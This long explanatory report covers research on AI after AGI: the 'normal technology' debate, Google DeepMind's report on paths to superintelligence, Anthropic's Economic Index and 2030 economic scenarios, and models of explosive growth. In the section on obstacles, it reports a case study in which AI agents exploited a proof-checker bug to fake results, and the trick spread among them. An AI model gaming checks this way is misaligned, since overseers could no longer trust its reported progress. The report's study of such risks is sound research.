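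They also expect people to stay in charge. As AI takes over tasks, a growing share of human work would be directing and checking it. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they don't try to see beyond this world of advanced but controllable AI. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial society, but futile to predict electricity or computers. This argument directly challenges research on the decades after AGI.

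If change is slow, MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument loses most of its urgency, because institutions would have time to adapt. Slow change weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument less, since it doesn't depend on a sudden leap. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether human oversight can survive competition. Jobs directing AI could last if companies that keep people in charge of AI do as well as those that don't, but if those companies keep losing business, the jobs will disappear too, however slowly.

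The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A Stanford report cited in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) found that 88 percent of organisations used AI in 2025, which counts against slow adoption in the simplest sense. But the figure doesn't show how much of their work AI does, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow to reorganise after they first use AI. Employment and wage data, covered in a later section, are a better test of that.

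Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported in February that, for this reason, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had proposed measuring the two separately in AI agents. An agent that usually gets the right answer but fails unpredictably still needs somebody to check its work, which would slow its adoption.

The rapid gains in AI's abilities, such as the mathematical proof and the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues describe, are weaker evidence against the essay than they may seem, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow for fast invention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also warned against changing one's mind because of a single product. They found it strange that readers took new interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, even though this favoured their side. By the same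 standard, the release of GPT-6 Astra a year later doesn't refute them.

Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, would be a much bigger problem for their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. He still didn't think any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attacks the framework on this point, arguing that effects which arrive gradually at first may not stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't make AI normal.

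Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) reports a first attempt to test this. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They see a widening gap between such work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. The study dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and they plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion had begun, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. Repeated tests of this kind could show how close AI is to that point.

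The two sides have moved closer on what to do now. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. In November 2026, when they and Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL, they wrote that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they treat alignment as only one of several defences a society will need.

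## Google DeepMind's post-AGI team and its report on the path to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse published their case for early preparation in March 2025. The next month, Google DeepMind advertised in London for a scientist to study what comes after AGI. In June 2026, fourteen of the lab's researchers, including Legg, posted *From AGI to ASI*, a long technical report on how AI might advance from human level to superintelligence and what might stop it.

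### What the job notices asked for

Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, with applications closing on 23 April 2025. The lab wanted someone to lead research on how AGI could affect economics, law, health and education. The advertisement also listed machine consciousness and the step from AGI to ASI as research subjects. Applicants needed expertise in at least one of these subjects, a technical doctorate or similar industry experience, and experience working with large language models.

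404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* treated the vacancy sceptically. No lab had shown evidence that it was close to AGI, and critics had described talk of AGI as marketing that raises AI companies' value and draws attention away from the harm their products already do. The work Google DeepMind's researchers published afterwards is better evidence than a job advertisement of whether the company is serious about this research.

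By March 2026, Google DeepMind was using the same job title for a narrower role. *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026) asked for someone to study how AI technology itself might develop after AGI. The main subjects were scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with more computing power or more agents), ways to measure systems that outperform people, and numerical forecasts of AI progress. The listing no longer included law, health, education or machine consciousness.

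The new wording shows that the lab wanted a more technical scientist for this post, but not that it had given up the other subjects. In the March notice, the lab still mentions an "interdisciplinary post-AGI research team" and asks the new scientist to engage with AI's wider social and economic effects. Work on machine consciousness also continued. 404 Media reported in *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* that Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at the lab, had argued in a new paper that no computer system will ever be conscious. The lab may have split one broad job into several specialised ones. The topics in the March notice closely resemble the questions that *From AGI to ASI* raised three months later.

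Google DeepMind advertised for a senior AI economist in November 2025 and began its search for a Chief AGI Economist two months later. Business Today reported that the chief economist would study "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources". The work would include agent-based models, which simulate many households or companies, each following its own rules, to see how the whole economy behaves. Imas, the lab's Director of AGI Economics, is also a professor at the University of Chicago. His title differs from the advertised one, so he may not have filled that exact post.

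Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that forecasts by individual economists are not very useful. He prefers to assume an outcome, such as a labour share of zero, work out what would have to be true for it to happen, and then collect data to check whether it is happening. One thing to measure is how much people will pay for human involvement. In an experiment Imas helped run, people offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI when each was the only copy. When there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human print, but the same amount for the AI print. If this preference for human work is strong enough across enough jobs, people could keep earning a large share of income even after machines can do most of their tasks, but Imas says nobody has the data to tell whether it is.

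### How high the bar for superintelligence is

Genewein and colleagues also set out several ways AI could develop after AGI instead of making a single forecast, and they ask what evidence would distinguish them. They have revised the report since June, and the details here come from the third version, dated 11 November 2026.

Under the report's definition, an ASI must outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on virtually every kind of task. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, don't qualify because each is superhuman at only one task. A single ASI could consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel.

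The team considered another definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it makes people sound obsolete. Even if people could not improve the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to decide which problems were worth working on.

Nobody could run the ten-year test in practice. Genewein and colleagues concede that people might not recognise an ASI if they had one, especially if they gave it only routine work.

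### Universal AI as the theoretical endpoint

To find out how far above people AI could go in principle, the report uses a mathematical theory called Universal AI. Its central idea is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the world it is in and proceeds as follows:

1. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate.
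2. It treats worlds with shorter programs as more likely, which is a precise form of the preference for simple explanations.
3. After each observation, it raises the probability of the worlds that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time, averaged across all the worlds according to their probability.

The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weighting:

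score of agent π = sum over all worlds μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given world, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that world. A world whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI has the highest possible score, so no agent does better on average, though some may do better in particular worlds.

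No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and do so better with more computing power. With the simple approximations, even small gains would require computing power to grow impossibly fast. The theory therefore supports only the conclusion that no known principle limits machine intelligence to near the human level. It doesn't provide engineers with a method for getting further or an estimate of how long that would take.

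Other limits apply to any ASI. Signals can't travel faster than light, living cells can only grow so fast, and some problems would take more computation than any machine could perform. But these limits rarely determine what an ASI could do in practice. Perfect chess would require searching impossibly many positions, yet chess programs use approximations good enough to beat every human player. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues say nobody can yet predict whether an ASI could cure ageing or unify physics.

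They stress that ASI would not be all-powerful. Pethokoukis (2026) found this less reassuring than it sounds in his mostly favourable review, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He suspected that people who bother to deny that ASI could achieve feats such as curing ageing and uploading brains may think it quite capable of them, and he quoted Hassabis predicting asteroid mining and nuclear fusion.

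### Why effective compute may grow tenfold a year

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, a data centre that uses it has in effect doubled in size. Three trends multiply together:

| Factor | Growth per year | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5 times | A dollar buys more computation |
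| Investment | 2.5 times | Companies spend more dollars on hardware |
| Algorithms | 3 times | The same result takes less computation |

The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 because each factor is uncertain. Four years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10,000. One study they cite estimates that algorithms contribute a factor of 6 a year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

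Investment looks like the hardest of the three trends to sustain. If spending on hardware grew 2.5-fold every year for a decade, it would end up almost 10,000 times as high. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and be about 400 times as high after four years, instead of 10,000 times.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate growth at the full rate with a first AGI so expensive that its owner can run only 1,000 copies. A year later the owner could run 10,000, and after five years 100 million, or one million working a hundred times faster. If investment stayed flat, the owner could run about 1.8 million copies after five years, which is still far more than any company's research staff.

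This arithmetic doesn't show how much more capable each copy would become. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, tenfold annual growth yields one step a year, but if ability rises in proportion to computing power, progress would be explosive. Scaling laws have predicted the performance of larger models well in many cases but failed in others, and Genewein and colleagues say no definitive answer is possible.

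### Cheap mental work without better models

Even if models stopped becoming more capable, their existing abilities could keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call the result cognitive industrialization, in which companies standardise automated mental work and build the infrastructure to supply it on a large scale. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, covers the idea in a separate section before discussing the routes to ASI.

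The cost of a fixed piece of work depends on two of the three trends. Better hardware and better algorithms together cut it by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, every year. More investment buys more computation but doesn't directly make it cheaper. At a slightly slower rate, with costs falling fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost:

- after six years, $1 billion ÷ 4^6, or about $250,000
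- after ten years, $1 billion ÷ 4^10, or about $950

A billion-dollar workload might be a huge team of AI agents working for months on one scientific problem. Only large companies and governments could pay for it now. A university department might be able to afford it in six years, and a student in ten.

This requires continued gains in efficiency but no further breakthrough in what AI can do. Most past gains from algorithms came from many small improvements, and companies have an obvious reason to keep making them.

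Prices could still fall more slowly than costs. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist. As models improve, an hour of computing becomes more valuable, and customers compete for it. That competition might ease if models stopped improving, but cheaper mental work could also create new demand.

Cognitive industrialization matters for post-AGI planning because it means much of the economic problem could arise without superintelligence. To replace a bookkeeper, an AI agent only has to be as good as the bookkeeper and cost less. Organisations would still have to change how they work before they could use such agents widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that step to be slow.

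### Larger models, new methods and groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

The most familiar route is scaling, which means building larger models, training them on more data and giving them more computing power. It is also the only route with enough history to extrapolate from. More computing power lets a system search through more possibilities, but blind search soon becomes hopeless. Chess programs, for example, are strong because they concentrate on promising moves. A model's built-in assumptions help it in the same way at first, but may hold it back later. If that happens, more computing power helps less and less, and somebody has to change the design.

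A new paradigm would be a much bigger change of design. Developers now train a large neural network to predict text, refine it with feedback, and let it reason for a while before it answers. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that this method is not enough for AGI. Additions to it might fill some gaps, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. A new paradigm might instead involve chips that imitate nerve cells, or training that begins with trial and error rather than text. Nobody can forecast such a discovery. A better method might also look worse than the current one until somebody tried it on a large scale, which would mean using hardware and software designed for the current method.

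ASI could also emerge from a group of agents, none of them cleverer than a person. Companies and universities already solve problems that no individual could, and AI agents would have some advantages over their staff. An AI chief executive could talk to everyone in a company of thousands, while a human one has to rely on layers of managers, and some information gets lost along the way. Agents could also directly share what they learned, and a company could start more copies of them within hours. The agents might take orders from a central authority, or buy and sell services in a market that nobody planned.

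Adding more agents may not by itself make a group more intelligent. Human groups benefit from members with different skills and knowledge, and a thousand copies of one model may lack that variety. Larger groups also need more coordination. *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from November 2026, examines this problem in firms. Genewein and colleagues want "multi-agent scaling laws" that would show which tasks benefit from more agents, and whether a larger group uses computing power better than a larger model.

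### When AI improves AI

Recursive improvement is the least predictable of the four routes. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to the ways human abilities have grown:

- Like genetic change, AI could improve the design of AI systems, including their code and chips.
- Like culture, AI could produce proofs, software and other data from which later systems learn.
- Like the division of labour, AI agents could specialise, which would save resources and pay for more agents and further specialisation.

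They illustrate the third with Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity, even with every relevant textbook, if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows how the second can work. It played against itself, searched ahead to find better moves than its first choices, and trained on the results. Repeating this made it superhuman at chess and Go without any change to its basic design. But much research has no test of success as quick and reliable as checking who won a game of chess. AlphaZero's progress also levelled off eventually.

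Weak loops of this kind already exist, since researchers use AI to write code, plan experiments and help design chips. What matters is whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same, so the time needed to double is constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity that is growing. If x is AI capability and k is a constant, the simplest equations are:

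- exponential: rate of change of x = k × x
- hyperbolic: rate of change of x = k × x²

In this example, both curves start at 1 and reach 2 after one year:

| Time | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year 6 months | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 year 9 months | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 4 | Infinite |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. This is the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Nothing physical can grow to infinity, and real growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve as it uses up resources or runs into steps that can't be sped up.

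For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on waiting for experiments. If AI reduced the 80 days to nothing, the project would be five times as fast. Even a far better AI could then speed it up only by making the experiments fewer or shorter. Chip factories impose similar delays.

The early part of an S-shaped curve can look like exponential or hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues warn that small differences in growth rates matter greatly in the long run and are hard to measure at the start. A few years of rapid progress therefore aren't enough to predict where the curve will flatten.

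### What could slow progress down

The report lists seven possible obstacles. Each would affect some routes more than others.

| Obstacle | Routes it would slow most | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Scaling | Simulations, data made by AI, learning from interaction |
| Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Scaling, groups of agents, recursive improvement | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
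| Today's neural networks reach their limits | Scaling | New paradigms |
| Research gets harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Scaling, recursive improvement | Groups of agents, learning directly from the physical world |
| Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Scaling, recursive improvement | Tests that AI creates and runs |
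| Governments or the public slow AI down | All four | Competition between companies and countries |

The supply of high-quality text may run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained carelessly on its own output may stop improving or get worse. The output is more useful if there is a way to separate good from bad, such as the game results used to train AlphaZero.

Genewein and colleagues consider whether research gets harder, using a well-known estimate that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or after just under two years if investment stayed flat. They conclude that the increasing difficulty of research may be a minor obstacle.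 But faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster, and adding AI researchers doesn't shorten the wait for physical experiments.

The idea that AI can't form new concepts comes from Lerchner, one of the report's authors. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because an agent with experience has to connect symbols to physical reality. His work on machine consciousness therefore bears directly on the path to ASI. The report gives the example of a model trained only on science from before Newton. Even if it had as much text as a modern model, it would have no calculus or concept of universal gravitation, and the authors think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity.

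AI's recent results in mathematics test part of this argument. The report's references include an October 2026 paper by Anthropic's Claude with a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic. The algorithm is fast enough to contradict a widely used hypothesis in computer science. So training on human work doesn't limit AI to what people already know. But Lerchner's claim is about new basic concepts, and a better algorithm for a problem people had already defined doesn't refute it. If he is right, a group of AI agents might still become superhuman through speed and numbers, but the deepest scientific advances would require slower contact with the physical world.

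The measurement problem is that AI systems under pressure to improve a score may find ways to raise it without doing the work. It seems to be a later addition to the report, since Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告* ("Major report from Google DeepMind"), a Chinese summary of the June version, lists only the other six obstacles. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop it.

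If a lab let such a group improve AI systems, the lab might record rapid progress when the systems had only got better at gaming the tests. People can't check every result once the work is too hard for them to understand or arrives faster than they can read it. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI create new tests, or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Scientific progress is harder to fake than a test score, but it gives slow and unreliable feedback.

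A deliberate slowdown could affect every route, because a government can restrict AI research whatever approach it takes. A serious accident or widespread job losses could build support for a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries would coordinate well, since one that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Pethokoukis, who favours faster technological progress, considers government action one of the most plausible obstacles.

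### Where the report is open to challenge

There is still little detailed outside criticism of the report's assumptions. Pethokoukis raises only mild doubts, such as that large groups of agents might get bogged down in bureaucracy and that counting on big breakthroughs "isn't much of a strategy". The strongest challenge is still Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against planning for superintelligence, made in an essay that predates the report. Genewein and colleagues cite the essay but don't answer that argument in detail.

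The team thinks AI is unlikely to stop at exactly the human level, because several of the obstacles would have to block progress completely at the same point. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They also consider an explosive transition possible, and say that reaching ASI within "the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". These forecasts are too uncertain for a government to use in choosing a date for a new tax system.

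Better forecasts would need measurements that don't exist yet. Genewein and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI research that AI does, and looking for scaling laws that researchers could use to predict from early data when recursive improvement will level off. They also want models that link computing power to AI's abilities and to economic growth, and tests that still work when no person can do the tasks. Only the labs have some of the necessary data, such as exact gains in algorithmic efficiency, so outside researchers have to estimate it indirectly.

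Genewein and colleagues also assume that researchers will solve safety and alignment well enough, even for systems beyond AGI. They do this to concentrate on technology, and they warn that the assumption is a significant one. If it fails, unsafe systems could do great damage, and labs might be unable to use them for research, which would slow recursive improvement. The report leaves open whether superhuman AI would be easier or harder to align than today's, and whether a government that wanted to slow AI down should tax its development or prohibit some of it.

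## Anthropic's shift from measuring AI use to studying its consequences

The measurements Genewein and colleagues propose depend partly on data that only the labs hold. Anthropic has published some of its data since 2025, starting with statistics on what people use Claude for. By autumn 2026 its economists were also modelling how AI might affect jobs and wages by 2030. One of them, Anton Korinek, had co-written a paper on whether automated research could make economic growth explosive.

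### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in 2025, on the kinds of work people give to Claude. Claude does most of the sorting, so researchers don't have to read private conversations. The method, part of which Anthropic (2026) described in its January edition, works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic takes a sample of conversations and anonymises the transcripts.
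2. Claude answers the same questions about each one. They include whether the user is working, studying or doing something personal, how much Claude decides for itself, and whether it succeeds.
3. A classifier matches each conversation to an occupational task, using O*NET, a US government list of the tasks in each occupation.
4. Researchers analyse totals, and combine occupations when the numbers are small enough to threaten someone's privacy.

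A request for a marketing plan counts as work that marketing managers do, even if it comes from a baker. Anthropic can't be sure what job the user has. The results also depend on how well Claude judges its own conversations.

The index separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. The user might give one instruction, such as to translate a document, or have Claude edit an email and then ask for a more casual version. In augmentation, Claude assists a user who contributes more along the way. These labels describe conversations and don't show whether a job has been automated. A translator might have Claude write every first draft, which the index would count as automation, and still have plenty of work correcting the drafts.

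### What the June 2026 edition found

In the newest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) compares how people use different products. In Claude's chat and office products, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of messages. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers that can work through long tasks alone, the typical session that produces a blog post contains one human message.

Across all kinds of output, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same task. Claude Code also runs on the most capable models more often, but the difference was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet. So a new product could shift work from assistance to automation without any improvement in the model.

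Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text and reasoning as those about the worst-paid third. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this pattern looks more like AI assisting well-paid workers than replacing them. That is a fair description of chat in 2026, but it may not last if well-paid work moves to tools like Claude Code, as some blog writing already has.

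Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Almost 6 in 10 expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third saw a greater than 60 percent chance that one would lose their job within a year.

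The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Their optimism may be justified, or enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic couldn't rule out the second explanation, although the result changed little when it accounted for how long people had used Claude. The respondents also differed from the wider workforce. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women.

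### What one company's usage data leaves out

If a company replaced ten clerks with Claude, the index might record more conversations about clerical tasks, but it wouldn't show what happened to the clerks or who received the savings. Anthropic accepts that Claude's impact will be visible in national employment and productivity figures as much as in its usage logs.

The index also doesn't cover people who use other companies' models or no AI at all. Appel, McCrory and colleagues found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that use of Claude is uneven across countries and businesses. Claude's users therefore don't represent everyone else well.

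Sorting AI use by occupation may become less useful as AI advances, because O*NET lists only tasks that people do at work. AI agents that deal mainly with one another might do tasks that aren't part of any human occupation, and Anthropic warns that people and simple classifiers may not be able to follow what the agents do. After AGI, much of the economy could consist of such activity. Even a complete record of it would not show how governments should raise money or whether people could still influence them.

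Outside researchers have had few ways to use this data to investigate their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that "a handful of labs" hold most data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot earlier that year, three outside groups chose their own questions and designed studies of Claude's users. The groups depended on Anthropic to collect the data, but analysed the totals independently.

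### Paying for research on what to do

In April 2025, Anthropic appointed an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists to advise on the index and related research. Two months later it started the Economic Futures Programme, which offered research grants and planned policy symposiums in Washington and Europe. The programme was Anthropic's first organised step from measuring AI's effects to preparing for them. Councils and symposiums can improve research questions and collect proposals, but they don't test whether the proposals work.

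In 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to its Economic Futures Research Fund, which supports outside researchers studying possible remedies for economic disruption from AI. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five research areas, including how companies could shape AI's effects on their own workers and how to help people through changes in their working lives. Anthropic published its own policy proposals in June, organised by how severe the disruption becomes.

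Experiments the fund pays for could provide better evidence than surveys by comparing people who received help with people who didn't. But they would share the main weakness of OpenResearch's cash trial, because a retraining scheme that works while employers are hiring might fail once AI can also do the new job.

### What the Anthropic Institute has finished

In March 2026 Anthropic's economists joined the Frontier Red Team and the Societal Impacts team in the new Anthropic Institute. Jack Clark, who leads the institute, became the company's Head of Public Benefit. Besides Korinek and Botvinick, the early hires included Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, her task is to connect the economic research to how the company trains and develops models. In principle, a finding about jobs could then change how Claude behaves.

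Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda on 7 May, with questions on each of its four subjects. Most of the finished studies described here are about the first, jobs and the economy. The institute's teams published the June survey, the pilot with outside researchers and, in September, the three economic scenarios for 2030. A study of Anthropic's own workforce followed in October, and a study of how scientists use Claude, based on 207,049 sessions, followed in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported that data analysis accounted for a third of the sessions, although the scientists surveyed considered having ideas and gathering data more important to their results. The economics team's publications also include work on what robots can do and on AI agents that trade on people's behalf.

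Other parts of the programme were still being set up at launch, including work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI would interact with the legal system, which Botvinick was to lead. The institute also asked who should be told if AI systems began to improve themselves, and who should govern them, but these were research questions rather than rules that a company or government could apply.

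The workforce study is useful because few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that staff used interactively. Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract processing. Over the same period, junior technical posts became a smaller share of hiring, and managers increasingly looked for judgment and the ability to work independently.

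People's attention became the limiting factor. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that human work would shift towards directing and checking AI. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' concern about oversight, because people who check AI with software no longer see most of what it does.

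As the study suggests, Anthropic may be an early example of what other companies will experience. But it sells the AI it uses, and its staff know the technology unusually well. The junior share of hiring fell as agents spread, but this doesn't prove that agents caused the fall.

### Three American economies in 2030

The September scenarios are the clearest example of the shift from measurement to planning. Korinek and colleagues' model starts from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much more productive it makes them. Its other inputs are how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, how many new tasks it creates, and how hard it is for people to change occupations. The Economic Index provides some evidence on how Claude's users work today, but nobody can observe the values for 2030, so Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to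 the three scenarios.

In the table, the GDP figures and workers' shares come from Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Multiplying them gives the last two rows.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
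| Total income of workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Total income of capital owners | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in all three economies. The extreme economy produces $10 trillion more than the modest one, and owners of capital receive all of the extra. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Clark said that such growth would give governments options "unimaginable today". Governments would have the money only if they taxed capital or spending more effectively, because total wages would not have grown.

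The $20 trillion would also be divided differently. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. This is because different tasks are complements in the model. If AI makes it cheap to design buildings and prepare permit applications, more construction projects go ahead, and builders can charge more.

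Builders keep that advantage only as long as machines can't do their work. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In his 2024 paper on AGI, Korinek assumed that robots would soon match people at physical work, so an electrician's prospects there are very different from those in the model. The scenarios are better suited to studying the period before AGI than the decades after it.

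Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the answers into the model. The median answers produced an economy close to the substantial scenario, and about 10 percent of respondents had views that matched the extreme one. The survey shows what the public expects, but it isn't evidence of which scenario will happen.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. AI's effects on the labour market have been small so far, which fits the start of an extreme scenario as well as it fits a modest one. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

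Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic published some of the objections it had not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

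### When automated research makes growth explosive

Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to new discoveries raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold up research. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. Their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other, so it cannot produce the explosive growth that Korinek studied elsewhere.

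That other study, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation. It examines when growth would keep accelerating, as in the hyperbolic curve of the previous section. Korinek is one of its four authors.

The equation MacAskill and Moorhouse used is enough to show the basic loop:

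growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and S is research effort. Once AI does all the research, effort depends on computing power, C, and on how efficiently software uses it, so S = C × A. Substituting this gives:

growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With computing power fixed, each software improvement makes the next one come faster if λ ÷ β is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, the extra AI researchers can't make up for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and growth slows.

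MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology in general, 0.75 and 2.4, give a ratio of 0.31, which is far too low for an explosion. The ratio for AI software may be different. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that researchers conventionally estimate it by comparing past growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in the research inputs that produced it. If quality grew faster than the inputs, the ratio is above 1.

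A rough calculation with figures from Genewein and colleagues shows how uncertain it is whether the loop fades or explodes. If research inputs grew in line with total computing power, they would rise 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5), while algorithms improve threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 132 percent and 110 percent. Dividing the algorithms' rate by the inputs' rate gives 0.83, so the loop fades. But one estimate they cite has algorithms improving sixfold a year, which raises the ratio to 1.36, and the loop explodes. The calculation ignores human researchers, and counting them could change both results.

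Davidson and colleagues put AI research in a network with the rest of the economy, which adds two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field helps research in others. For instance, better software could help design better chips, which would provide more computing power for software research. Economic feedback occurs when automation raises output and some of the additional income pays for more research.

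Their model has many sectors, but the same simple equation can illustrate the effect. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in software eventually leads to x percent more computing power, through better chips and higher spending. Growth then accelerates if:

(λ ÷ β) × (1 + x) > 1

With a ratio of 0.83, software research alone would slow down. If x were 0.25, the left side would be 1.04 and growth would accelerate. So even if software can't sustain explosive growth by itself, a fairly small contribution from elsewhere could be enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition as a requirement that every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually return more than a dollar in output.

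Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In practice, that would mean several years of accelerating growth, for as long as the assumptions held.

The 5 percent is easier to imagine than fully automated software research. At Anthropic, agents already worked far more hours than employees, but people's limited attention still constrained the agents' work.

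### What would stop the loop

Growth would not explode if good ideas became scarce too quickly or the feedback from chips and investment were too weak. Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. In the research project from the previous section, even if 80 of the 100 days could be cut to zero, the remaining 20 would limit the speedup to a factor of five.

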